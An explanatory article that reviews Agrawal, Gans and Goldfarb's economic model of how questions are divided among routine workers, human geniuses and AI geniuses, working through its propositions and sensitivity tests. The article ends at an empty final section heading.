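# "Genius on Demand": Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's Model of Transformative AI and Human Workers

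## The question the paper asks and the assumptions it makes

*Genius on Demand* (2025), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, is a paper in economic theory about how to divide intellectual work between people and transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The authors study one version of it, an effectively unlimited supply of artificial geniuses, and ask which questions should go to ordinary knowledge workers, which to rare human geniuses and which to AI. In their model, the human geniuses move to the questions farthest from anything known, and the ordinary knowledge workers may lose all their work. The paper uses no data, and its results follow from three short formulas and a list of assumptions.

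### Origin and versions

The conference draft of "Genius on Demand" is dated 8 September 2025. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb presented it on 18 and 19 September at a Stanford workshop held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American economists' research network, which issued it as Working Paper 34316 in October. It is now the opening chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a collection of sixteen studies that the University of Chicago Press published in September 2026. A comment by the economist Luis Garicano follows the chapter.

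The versions seem to differ little, judging by their abstracts. The model is "simplified" in the September draft's abstract and "simple" in the working paper's, but the two abstracts otherwise match. The catalogue entry for the chapter uses the working paper's abstract, so it doesn't show whether the authors revised the text for the book. Both abstracts contrast the edges of a field with "midpoints between known answers", although the model has only one known answer and therefore no such midpoints.

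Agrawal organised the workshop and edited the book with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. In their introduction, they quote Brynjolfsson's instruction to the participants to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists" and work out what it would mean for their area. So *Genius on Demand* takes the arrival of AI geniuses as given and does not forecast whether or when they will arrive.

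### What the authors mean by a genius

"A technology like that" referred to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei used it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to sum up "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a model could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, on separate tasks or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay that treats such a country as a possible threat to national security (Fortune, 2026).

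Agrawal and colleagues take from this picture the vast number of copies and the ability to work out new answers. They leave out the speed and the bottlenecks Amodei lists in his essay, which include slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and the limits of physics. In the model, the only limit on a genius is how far a question lies from existing knowledge.

To explain what sets a genius apart from other knowledge workers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb borrow an anecdote about the mathematician John von Neumann from Halmos's *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). Von Neumann was asked to solve a puzzle in which two cyclists start twenty miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The puzzle is to find how far the fly travels. The trick is to notice that the cyclists meet after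 one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The long way is to add up the legs. On the first leg, the fly and the oncoming bicycle close the 20-mile gap at a combined 25 miles an hour, so the fly covers 12 miles. By then the bicycles are 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original distance, so each leg is a fifth as long as the one before, and 12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + … comes to 15. Von Neumann answered at once, and the questioner supposed that he had heard the trick before. Von Neumann asked what trick he meant, and said that all he had done was sum the infinite series.

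Agrawal and colleagues read the story this way: normal mathematicians shorten a problem with a trick, while von Neumann could work from first principles and in effect reproduce the knowledge that the answer required. A genius in their sense is therefore someone for whom working the answer out afresh is cheap. The fit is loose in one respect, since the trick in the story gives the exact answer, whereas ordinary workers in the model can only guess. (Halmos also warned that many of the von Neumann stories are "undocumented and unverifiable".)

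A less famous passage in Halmos fits the model better. When von Neumann needed standard facts about integration, he developed the theory himself up to the point where he could use it, and if he needed the same facts for a later paper, he started again from the beginning. Agrawal and colleagues mean something similar when they call the knowledge of a genius "new but ephemeral". The genius produces it to answer one question, and it doesn't add to anyone else's stock of knowledge.

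### Questions on a line

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb take their way of measuring how new a question is from Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), a theory of scientific research that *Econometrica* published in 2025. In this theory, every question is a point on a line and has exactly one correct answer, which is a number. Knowledge is the set of questions whose answers people have already found. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Carnehl and Schneider give the example that proteins with similar amino-acid sequences usually fold into similar shapes, so each structure that biologists determine in the laboratory helps them predict others.

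Carnehl and Schneider allow any number of known answers, but Agrawal and colleagues keep only one. Their line runs from 0 to 1, the known point is at 1/2, and new questions arrive evenly along the line. The only relevant feature of a question is then its distance d from the known point, which ranges from 0 to 1/2.

Both papers assume that the answers follow a Brownian motion, the mathematician's standard model of a path that wanders at random. Picture someone who starts at the known answer and walks along the line of questions, tossing a coin at every tiny step. Heads moves the answer up a hair, tails moves it down a hair. Because up and down are equally likely, the best guess about any distant answer is still the known answer. But the tosses add up, and the guess gets worse. The expected squared error, which statisticians call the variance, grows in exact proportion to distance:

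variance at distance d = d

Carnehl and Schneider illustrate this with a known answer of 42. At distances of 1, 4 and 16, the best guess is always 42, and the variance equals the distance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is 1, 2 and 4.

### What each worker is worth

A worker who receives a question can act on an answer or abstain. If the worker chooses the action a when the true answer is y, the payoff is

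1 − (a − y)²/q

and abstaining pays 0. A perfect answer is worth 1, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Abstaining stands for leaving things as they are. Carnehl and Schneider have in mind something like climate policy, where a government can carry on with business as usual on any issue about which too little is known.

The number q sets how much error is tolerable in a decision. A guess is better than abstaining whenever it is within √q of the truth, which is why Carnehl and Schneider use the term "error tolerance". Agrawal and colleagues describe q as the importance of precision or the strength of the outside option. That wording can mislead, because precision matters most when q is small.

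The value of a routine worker follows in two steps. Routine workers know only what everybody knows, so they extrapolate from the known point. For any action a, the expected squared error is the variance d plus the square of the gap between a and the best guess. The worker can do nothing about d but can close the gap by acting on the best guess itself. What remains is

value of a routine worker = 1 − d/q, up to distance q, and 0 beyond it

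The value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at d = q. Past that point, a guess would do more harm than good on average, so the worker abstains. The parameter q is therefore both a tolerance for error and a precision threshold on the line of questions.

Geniuses do not guess. They produce the exact answer to any question, which is worth 1, but the effort costs them more the farther the question lies from the known point. The authors set that cost at η times the square of the distance for a human genius, and at η_AI times the square of the distance for an AI genius:

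value of a human genius = 1 − ηd²

value of an AI genius = 1 − η_AI d²

A lower cost parameter means a more efficient genius. The table shows the three formulas evaluated at the illustrative values q = 1/4, η = 1 and η_AI = 2.

| Distance d | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
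| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

All three are equally good at the known point. A short distance from it, the routine worker already loses some value, while the geniuses lose almost none, because their loss depends on the square of the distance, which is tiny when the distance is small.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the two types of human worker with examples from three professions. In medicine, the routine worker is a resident who applies standard differential diagnoses, and the genius is a specialist who diagnoses an unusual presentation. In law, a paralegal applies precedent to routine cases, while a senior attorney develops a novel legal theory. In software, a developer implements known algorithms for familiar problems, while a research scientist creates new algorithms for unsolved ones. "Genius" therefore includes specialists like these as well as figures like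 von Neumann. Both types start from the same public knowledge and differ only in how they use it, whereas workers in the most closely related model, by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, differ in how much they know.

### Why the cost of genius curves upward

"Genius on Demand" assumes that the genius's cost rises with the square of distance, which departs from the Carnehl and Schneider model it draws on. In that model, a researcher picks a range of possible answers to search and succeeds if the truth lies inside it. The vaguer the initial guess, the wider the range must be for the same chance of success. The cost of searching rises with the square of that range, so it is proportional to the variance of the guess. Beyond the outermost known answer, variance is proportional to distance, so doubling the distance doubles the cost. Between two known answers, the cost flattens out because a researcher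 who moves away from one approaches the other.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the change in a footnote. They think of a genius's answer as the product of cognitive effort or capacity, not of a search, and say the cost of such effort or capacity should be convex, meaning each further step costs more than the last. Under their formula, a question twice as far away costs four times as much to answer. They add that their broad conclusions would still hold if costs were linear for both human and AI geniuses.

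There is probably a second reason the search formula would not have worked unchanged. Carnehl and Schneider's researchers can fail, and the cost of searching rises without limit as the chance of success approaches certainty, because the answers follow a random path that could in principle have gone anywhere. In that framework, a genius who is always exactly right would have an infinite search cost.

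The two papers also use the framework differently. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers choose their own questions, and each discovery becomes public knowledge. Much of its value comes from making everyone's guesses about nearby questions more precise. In *Genius on Demand*, the questions are given rather than chosen, and each answer is useful only for its own question and doesn't add a second known point.

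### The assumptions

Six assumptions fix the sizes of the quantities in the model.

- q < 1/2. Routine workers cannot usefully answer everything. They cover the stretch of line within q of the known point, a share 2q of all questions, and the rest are too novel for guesswork. With q = 1/4 that leaves half the questions beyond them.
- η ≤ 4. Human geniuses can usefully answer everything. At the farthest distance, 1/2, a human genius's cost is η/4, so the value stays at or above zero as long as η is no larger than 4. The authors set no such ceiling for AI. An AI genius's value falls to zero at a distance of 1/√η_AI, which one can call its reach, just as q is the reach of a routine worker.
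- L_R ≥ 2q, where L_R is the number of routine workers. There are enough of them to take every question they can usefully answer, so an employer never runs short of paralegals or residents.
- L_G < 1, where L_G is the number of human geniuses and 1 stands for all the questions that arrive. Some questions must go without one.
- AI geniuses are available without limit. Once somebody has built the system, another copy is always to hand.
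- η_AI ≥ η. An AI genius is never more efficient than a human one, so on a question of any novelty it does at best equally well. Amodei's definition is more generous to the machines, since it asks for skill beyond that of the most capable humans.

The model also includes a manager, who sends each question to a single type of worker to maximise total value. "Genius on Demand" compares this role to hospital triage, project management or the layers of a hierarchy that pass work on to specialists. The manager does not answer questions, but knows how far each one lies from the known point and how much value each type of worker would produce by answering it. Agrawal and colleagues remark that routine workers would presumably cost less than geniuses on questions close to existing knowledge, but the value the manager maximises leaves out wages and any price for AI beyond the cost of distance.

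## Which workers answer which questions, before and after AI

Agrawal and colleagues solve the manager's problem before AI geniuses exist, just after they arrive, and once the manager is free to reassign everyone. The example used here for all three cases puts q = 0.25, η = 2 and η_AI = 3 into the paper's formulas and assumes enough human geniuses to answer 20% of the questions. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

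Every distance occurs twice, once on each side of the known point, so a band of distances 0.1 wide contains 20% of the questions, exactly the share that the human geniuses can cover. Total value here means the average value per question. It would be 1 if every question got a perfect answer at no cost, and it is 0.25 if the manager has only routine workers. The table shows how the best allocation assigns each question.

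| Distance from the known point | Share of questions | Before AI | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.223 | 44.5% | Routine workers | Routine workers | AI |
| 0.223 to 0.323 | 20% | Human geniuses | AI | AI |
| 0.323 to 0.4 | 15.5% | Nobody | AI | AI |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20% | Nobody | Human geniuses | Human geniuses |
| **Total value** | | **0.417** | **0.614** | **0.791** |

### Before AI: geniuses at the edge of routine competence

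One might expect the manager to give the hardest questions to the geniuses, since nobody else can answer them. One might also expect the opposite, since geniuses produce the most value on easy questions. Both guesses are wrong, because what matters is how much a genius adds to what would happen otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues call this gap the genius's absolute advantage. Within the routine workers' range it is the genius's value minus the routine worker's:

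(1 − ηd²) − (1 − d/q) = d/q − ηd²

Beyond distance q, routine workers abstain, so the gap is simply the genius's own value, 1 − ηd².

In the example, the gap between what a genius and a routine worker produce grows with distance up to 0.25, where the routine worker's output reaches zero, and shrinks after that. At 0.1, the genius produces 0.98 and the routine worker 0.60, so the genius adds only 0.38. At 0.25, the genius adds 0.875. At 0.45, the routine worker still produces nothing, but the genius's own output has fallen to 0.595.

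Under Proposition 1 of the paper, geniuses are therefore assigned first to the questions where this gap is largest, then down the ranking until no geniuses are left. Routine workers answer the remaining questions within their range, and the others go unanswered.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a manager has assigned a genius to a question with a gap of 0.595 and left a question with a gap of 0.875 without one. Moving the genius to the second question loses 0.595 and gains 0.875, so the total rises by 0.28. Any allocation that can be improved by such a swap is not the best one, so the manager should assign geniuses to questions in order of gap, largest first. The proof relies on the model's assumptions that every question uses the same amount of a genius's capacity, however hard it is, and that routine workers are plentiful, so one is always available for an easy question that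 a genius leaves.

To find the band in the example, call its inner end a. Its outer end is then a + 0.1, and the gap must be the same at both ends, or shifting the band a little would raise the total:

4a − 2a² = 1 − 2(a + 0.1)²

The squared terms cancel, which leaves 4.4a = 0.98 and a ≈ 0.223. The geniuses therefore answer questions at distances from 0.223 to 0.323. They replace routine workers between 0.223 and 0.25, where a routine answer is worth at most 0.11. The hardest questions, more than a third of the total, get no answer.

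The total value is about 0.417. It would have been 0.369 if the manager had sent the geniuses to the hardest questions, from 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.289 if the manager had sent them to the easiest.

If more human geniuses became available, the band would widen in both directions, and the questions farthest from the known point would be the last ones outside the routine range to be answered. In the example, answering them takes enough geniuses for about 73% of all questions. The word "boundaries" in the paper's abstract refers to the limits of what routine workers can do, where scarce geniuses go, and not to the ends of the line of questions.

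The first geniuses are sometimes better used inside the routine workers' range than at its edge. The gain from a genius at distance d, d/q − ηd², peaks at d = 1/(2ηq), which is inside that range when η is above 1/(2q²). The penalty for distance, ηd², then grows so fast that correcting mediocre guesses adds more than answering questions at the edge. With q = 0.45 and η = 4, for instance, a genius adds 0.31 at distance 0.28 but only 0.19 at the edge.

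Agrawal and colleagues' assumptions leave little room for this case, although they treat it as equal to the other. They cap η at 4, so η can exceed 1/(2q²) only if q is above roughly 0.354, which means that routine workers can already handle more than 70% of all questions. At q = 0.25, the peak would move inside only if η were above 8, twice the cap.

### The short run: AI arrives and routine work stays put

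In the short run, the manager has an unlimited supply of AI geniuses but cannot yet take questions away from routine workers. Agrawal and colleagues justify this restriction by citing organisational rigidities, existing contracts and adjustment costs. Routine workers in the example therefore keep every question up to 0.223, and the manager divides the rest between human geniuses and AI.

The exchange argument still applies, but the alternative to a human genius has changed. Before AI, a question that no human genius took went to a routine worker or to nobody. Now it goes to an AI. A human genius adds

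(1 − ηd²) − (1 − η_AI d²) = (η_AI − η)d²

to what the AI would have produced, and this gap keeps growing with distance. In the example it is simply d², which comes to about 0.06 at the edge of routine competence and 0.20 at a distance of 0.45. So the human geniuses leave the edge for the farthest questions, from 0.4 to 0.5, and AI fills in behind them from 0.223 to 0.4. This three-tier pattern, with routine workers nearest the known point, AI in the middle and human geniuses at the far end, is Proposition 2. (Agrawal and colleagues call the human lead over AI "absolute advantage" here and "comparative advantage" in the abstract and in the proof of Proposition 3. The formula is the same.)

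Total value rises from 0.417 to 0.614, almost entirely because questions that went unanswered now get answers. Human geniuses now answer harder questions, so the average value of their answers falls from 0.85 to 0.59. Their contribution to total value shrinks even more. Without them, the total would have been 0.167 lower before AI but only 0.041 lower after it, because AI could do most of what they do. They move to the frontier because their advantage over AI is largest there, though it is small in this example.

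The introduction to the NBER volume describes the short run differently from the draft. Agrawal and his co-editors write that geniuses are underused at first, because most workflows avoid the non-routine problems that geniuses are good for, and managers are slow to redesign those workflows. In the draft, the non-routine questions go to AI at once, and routine work lags behind.

The later writing seems to stay closer to the introduction than to the formal model. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a blog post about a subsequent essay by Agrawal and Gans, reports that the supply of genius-level AI may at first overwhelm demand. The model cannot produce that result, because its questions arrive at a fixed rate and all are waiting to be answered.

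### The long run: AI takes the routine work too

Once the manager can reassign routine workers, AI takes over the questions they have kept if it does better on them. In the example, it does better at every distance. At a distance of 0.1, a routine worker produces 0.60 and an AI produces 0.97. At 0.2, the figures are 0.20 and 0.88. AI therefore answers every question at a distance below 0.4, and the routine workers have nothing to do. Total value rises again, from 0.614 to 0.791, which is nearly as large a gain as the one from answering the neglected questions.

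The human geniuses answer the same questions as before. Proposition 3 assigns them all questions beyond a threshold d*, set so that the number of these questions, 2(1/2 − d*), matches the number of human geniuses, L_G. This gives d* = (1 − L_G)/2, or 0.4 in the example. The threshold depends only on the number of human geniuses, not on how good they or the AI are, as long as AI can answer every question but has a higher cost parameter than they do.

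### How good AI must be to displace routine workers completely

Agrawal and colleagues state the condition for full displacement loosely in Proposition 3, where AI's cost parameter must be "sufficiently close" to that of human geniuses. They derive the exact condition a page later. AI is at least as good as a routine worker at distance d if

1 − η_AI d² ≥ 1 − d/q

Cancelling the 1s and dividing by d leaves η_AI d ≤ 1/q, or d ≤ 1/(η_AI q). Routine workers lose everything if this holds over their whole range, up to d = q. Putting q in for d gives

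η_AI ≤ 1/q²

The condition is easier to understand in terms of reach, the distance from the known point at which a worker's value falls to zero. Taking square roots and inverting gives 1/√η_AI ≥ q, where the left side is AI's reach and the right side is the routine workers'. Routine workers therefore lose all their questions once AI's reach matches theirs.

Matching routine workers at the outer limit is enough because AI's value curve bows upward, while theirs is a straight line. If both reach zero at the same distance, AI's curve is above the line everywhere in between.

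This condition does not involve human geniuses. In the example the limit is 1/0.25² = 16, which is eight times the human cost parameter of 2. An AI at that limit could not usefully answer any question that routine workers could not already answer, but it would still take all of their work. The abstract's condition for displacement, "if AI efficiency approaches human genius efficiency", is therefore sufficient but much stricter than the one derived from the model.

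The paper assumes that q is below 1/2, so the limit 1/q² is always above 4, the highest cost parameter at which a genius can still answer every question on the line. Any AI that can answer every question therefore displaces routine workers completely, whatever the value of q. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, accurately sums up the paper as a case in which routine workers lose out to "abundant, effective AI", though the AI need not be very effective.

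The bound that sets the condition for losing one's job in *Genius on Demand* also appears in a companion model, as a convenient assumption about experts. That model, Gans's *A Model of the Babbage Firm* (2025), studies how a firm divides mental work between experts and routine workers. It uses the same two value formulas but has no AI geniuses. In slides on the model, Gans assumes that the expert's cost parameter lies between 1/(4q²) and 1/q², which means the expert can reach at least as far as a routine worker and at most twice as far. He sets the upper limit so that the expert does better than routine workers around a single known point.

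### What survives if AI falls short

If AI is weak enough that η_AI is above 1/q², routine workers lose the easier questions to AI but keep some harder ones. AI does better at every distance below 1/(η_AI q), and routine workers do better from there to q.

This is again because a genius's loss grows with the square of distance, so close to the known point even a bad AI loses less than a routine worker. If η_AI = 100, which is very poor by the standards of the example, then at distance 0.02 the routine worker loses 0.08 of the full value and the AI loses 0.04. Improving the AI moves the crossover outward and narrows the ring, which disappears at η_AI = 1/q².

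This ring leaves routine workers little valuable work. With η_AI = 20, slightly above the limit of 16, it runs from 0.2 to 0.25. It holds 10% of the questions, and routine answers there are worth between 0.2 and nothing. Before AI, routine workers handled 44.5% of the questions, and their answers nearest the known point were worth almost 1. To use one of the paper's examples, a paralegal would lose the standard files and keep those where applying precedent is barely better than doing nothing. Human geniuses may take part of this ring too, since it lies next to where they add most over routine workers.

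Agrawal and colleagues describe the ring in a footnote and add that all questions beyond q would go to geniuses. That cannot be right for AI geniuses, because if η_AI is above 1/q², their reach is shorter than q and they would produce negative value on all of those questions. Only human geniuses could take them, and there may not be enough human geniuses to do so. In the example, half of all questions lie beyond q and the human geniuses can answer 20%.

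### Two loose ends in the draft

The abstract's stray mention of midpoints probably comes from a version of the model with more than one known answer. In the framework of Carnehl and Schneider, if two known answers lie a distance X apart, the variance of a guess between them is

d(X − d)/X

where d is the distance from the nearer one. It is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals X/4. A guess there is the least reliable in the gap, so the midpoint looks like the natural place to send an expert. But it is also where the expert has the farthest to go.

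In *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, Gans uses two known points and finds that the specialists at each have separate territories, with stretches for generalists in between. The example's numbers fit that result. If the two known answers are 0.8 apart and a genius can start from whichever is nearer, the genius adds 0.48 at the midpoint but 0.57 about 0.29 from either answer. The warning against midpoints would make sense in such a model.

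The other slip is in Proposition 2. Agrawal and colleagues write that human geniuses move to the farthest questions "within their previous allocation domain", and their proof ranks only the questions that human geniuses handled before AI. But the human geniuses have just enough capacity to answer all of those questions. In the example, their old domain runs from 0.223 to 0.323 and holds 20% of the questions, so filling it from the far end leaves every human genius where they started. AI replaces none of them and takes all the questions beyond 0.323. This reverses the three-tier pattern stated in the same proposition, because AI would hold the far end and the humans the middle.

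The restriction also lowers total value in the example, to 0.589 from the 0.614 reached when human geniuses are free to go out to 0.5. It isn't part of the short-run problem in Agrawal and colleagues' model, where the manager is only barred from taking questions away from routine workers. The three-tier pattern is the correct solution to that problem, and the words about the previous domain should be removed.

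## Which assumptions carry the predictions

Changing the assumptions of *Genius on Demand* one at a time shows which ones its predictions depend on. The calculations below are not in the paper. They keep q = 0.25, η = 2 and enough human geniuses for 20% of the questions, and they keep η_AI = 3 unless a test changes it.

### Human geniuses are at least as efficient as AI

The paper's assumption that η_AI is never below η keeps the human lead over AI, (η_AI − η)d², from turning negative.

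The prediction for human geniuses reverses if AI improves until η_AI = 1. The human lead becomes −d², so people do worse than AI everywhere except at the known point, by 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and by 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. With unlimited AI, the manager has no use for human geniuses. If contracts required the manager to use them anyway, the best place for them would be right beside the known point, where using them instead of AI would lower total value by less than 0.001. At the frontier, it would lower total value by 0.041, about sixty times as much.

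Even without a reversal, the paper's two main predictions are in tension. The abstract's condition for displacing routine workers is that AI efficiency approaches that of human geniuses. As it does, the human lead at the frontier shrinks toward zero, and at η_AI = η it makes no difference where the human geniuses work.

AI's results in mathematics during 2026 put the assumption under strain. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. As Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts, the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. In October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts at once, with solutions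 or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* A month before that, the company had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

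Famous, difficult problems like these need not be far from existing knowledge, even though they look like the far end of the line, where people do the work in the model. The contest over elliptic curves is a good example. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun set the record of 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* posed a rank of 30 as a challenge for AI, in the hope that a solution would come from a useful new idea. In August 2026 Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, produced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li have since retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Andrej Dujella's record page, *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), lists the curve and its 32 independent solutions.

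*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, treated the race as a sign of "AI's current limits". The searches that raised the record were AI-assisted but used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. In the model's terms, the question was hard but perhaps not very distant.

None of these results compares η_AI with η. A solved problem shows that AI can get that far at a price somebody was willing to pay, but not that having a person solve it would have cost more.

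Navier–Stokes comes closest to a direct comparison. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent almost a year on the same family of problems before their own breakthrough in August, as Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and in November they released a stronger solution than OpenAI's. The agents finished in far less calendar time but used far more hours of work. Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily throughout, so their work is not a clean measure of human effort either. The rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, may be a cleaner case, though mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

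The cost should also include failed attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. People fail too, and their failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis go back to the nineteenth century.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Judging research is an open-ended task. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss.

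So η_AI probably differs a lot between fields. Where a machine can check the answer, the assumption that people are at least as efficient at the frontier is now hard to defend, though the evidence does not refute it. In open-ended work, the assumption still looks reasonable. Either judgement could soon be out of date. In a June 2026 test, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level math problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*), and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five months later.

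### AI can answer every question

If η_AI is 9, well above the limit of 4 for covering the whole line, AI's reach is 1/3. Up to that distance, the human lead over AI is 7d², which rises. Beyond it AI has nothing to offer, and a human genius adds 1 − 2d², which falls. Human geniuses are therefore most useful around the edge of AI's reach. As before, the gap must be the same at both ends of their band:

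7a² = 1 − 2(a + 0.1)²

This gives a ≈ 0.309, so they answer questions at distances from 0.309 to 0.409. The 18% of questions that lie farther out go unanswered. The pattern is the same as before AI arrived, except that AI takes the place of the routine workers.

In the example, human geniuses stay at the far end until η_AI passes about 5.1, rather than exactly 4, because they can cover some ground that AI cannot. They also add more to total value when AI is weaker (0.145 at η_AI = 9, compared with 0.041 at η_AI = 3).

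Some evidence suggests that AI's reach is limited in this way outside mathematics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test of 25 machine learning research challenges, in which AI agents had 12 hours and powerful processors to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

The shape of the cost curve also matters when the AI is weak. The paper's claim that straight-line costs would leave its broad conclusions unchanged is true of a good AI, but not of one whose reach is shorter than that of routine workers. Under the paper's squared cost, an AI with a reach of 0.2 still takes over the routine workers' questions up to a distance (d) of 0.16. Under a straight-line cost, it takes over none of them, because it loses 5d on each question while the workers lose only 4d.

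### AI costs nothing to run, and nobody earns a wage

Now give each AI answer a running cost c, in the same units as the value of an answer and on top of the cost of distance. Routine workers do better than AI wherever

4d < c + 3d²

If the AI's running cost c is 0.5, half the value of a perfect answer, routine workers keep the questions at distances below about 0.14. These are the easiest 28% of the questions on the line. An inefficient AI with no running cost instead leaves routine workers the hardest questions they can handle.

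The running cost also shortens AI's reach, to about 0.41 at c = 0.5, and human geniuses then take questions closer to existing knowledge. The table shows the long-run allocation for several values of c. Human geniuses always take 20% of the questions.

| Running cost c | Routine workers keep | AI answers | Human geniuses' distances | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0% |
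| 0.05 | 2.5% | 77.5% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 67% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 40% | 0.339 to 0.439 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 44.5% | 0% | 0.223 to 0.323 | 35.5% |

At c = 0.75, AI is not used and the allocation is the same as before it arrived. At c = 0.05, routine workers are almost as badly off as if AI were free. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising the later essay by Agrawal and Gans, describes high-level cognition at near-zero marginal cost, which would put the economy in the top rows of the table.

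Routine workers can keep work and still be paid little for it. A manager would pay them no more per answer than their advantage over AI, which is c + 3d² − 4d, where d is the distance from the known point. With c = 0.5, that is 0.5 at the known point, 0.13 at a distance of 0.1 and nothing at 0.14. Pay can never exceed c, the advantage at the known point. If routine workers insisted on 0.2 per answer, they would keep only 16% of the questions instead of 28%.

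Agrawal and colleagues say they analyze how "income distribution" changes in the short and long run, but they derive no wages. Their model does imply a price for human geniuses, which is the most a manager would bid for slightly more of their time. Before AI, the extra time would go to questions at the edges of their band, where a genius adds 0.79. After AI arrives, it would go to questions at a distance of 0.4, where a genius adds only 0.16 to what AI would have produced. The highest price geniuses could charge therefore falls by about four-fifths when they move to the frontier.

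The same exercise gives an odd result for routine workers. The model assumes they are plentiful, so one more adds nothing even before AI exists. In a competitive market, their pay would already equal what they could earn elsewhere, so losing this work would not reduce their income. Any loss of income suggested by "completely displaced" would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of other jobs.

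### Answers vanish, questions are fixed and the manager knows every distance

Suppose two of the geniuses' answers, one 0.4 to each side of the known point, became public knowledge instead of being lost after use. Routine workers could then estimate the answers in between from the known answers on either side, and even their worst guesses, at the halfway points, would be worth 0.6. Routine workers alone would produce an average of 0.75 per question instead of 0.25, close to the 0.79 that AI and human geniuses together reach in the original example.

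A free AI would still outperform the routine workers on every question, since it too could start from the nearest known answer. But with a running cost of 0.5, AI could never produce more than 0.5 on any question, and the routine workers would do better on all of them. Abundant genius might therefore help ordinary workers in a large way, by giving them many more known answers to extrapolate from. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assumption.

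The Riemann proof is somewhere between these cases. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the hypothesis is true, so the answer is immediately useful to others. But Williams points out that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its reasoning contains ideas that other fields can use.

The model also assumes a fixed set of questions, on a line that ends at a distance of 1/2. In the example, AI's reach is 0.58, which is past the end of the line. If questions continued out to 0.7, the same number of human geniuses would work on those between about 0.51 and 0.61, around the edge of AI's reach, and leave the farthest ones alone. Research tends to raise new questions as it answers old ones. If the new ones lie farther out, people would work near the edge of AI's reach, wherever that is, rather than on the farthest questions.

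Finally, the model assumes that the manager knows how far away every question is. This knowledge adds little when AI is free and can answer everything. A manager who ignored distance and sent every question to AI would get 0.75, compared with 0.79 for perfect routing. The knowledge matters much more if AI is expensive or has limited reach, because a mistake can then leave a question with a worker who cannot answer it.

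Real managers would make such mistakes. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, as Williams reports. The weakness that Baig and colleagues found also matters here, because choosing between research proposals is closer to the manager's job than to the genius's.

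A related assumption is that the manager never has to check an answer, because geniuses are always exactly right. In mathematics, Lean nearly removes the need for the manager to check. Few other fields have an equivalent, and Agrawal and Gans acknowledge the problem in their later essay. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, they warn that an AI's solutions "may be persuasive on paper but fail in production", and they recommend pilots, audits and controlled comparisons. In the model, all of these would add to c.

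### AI works alone

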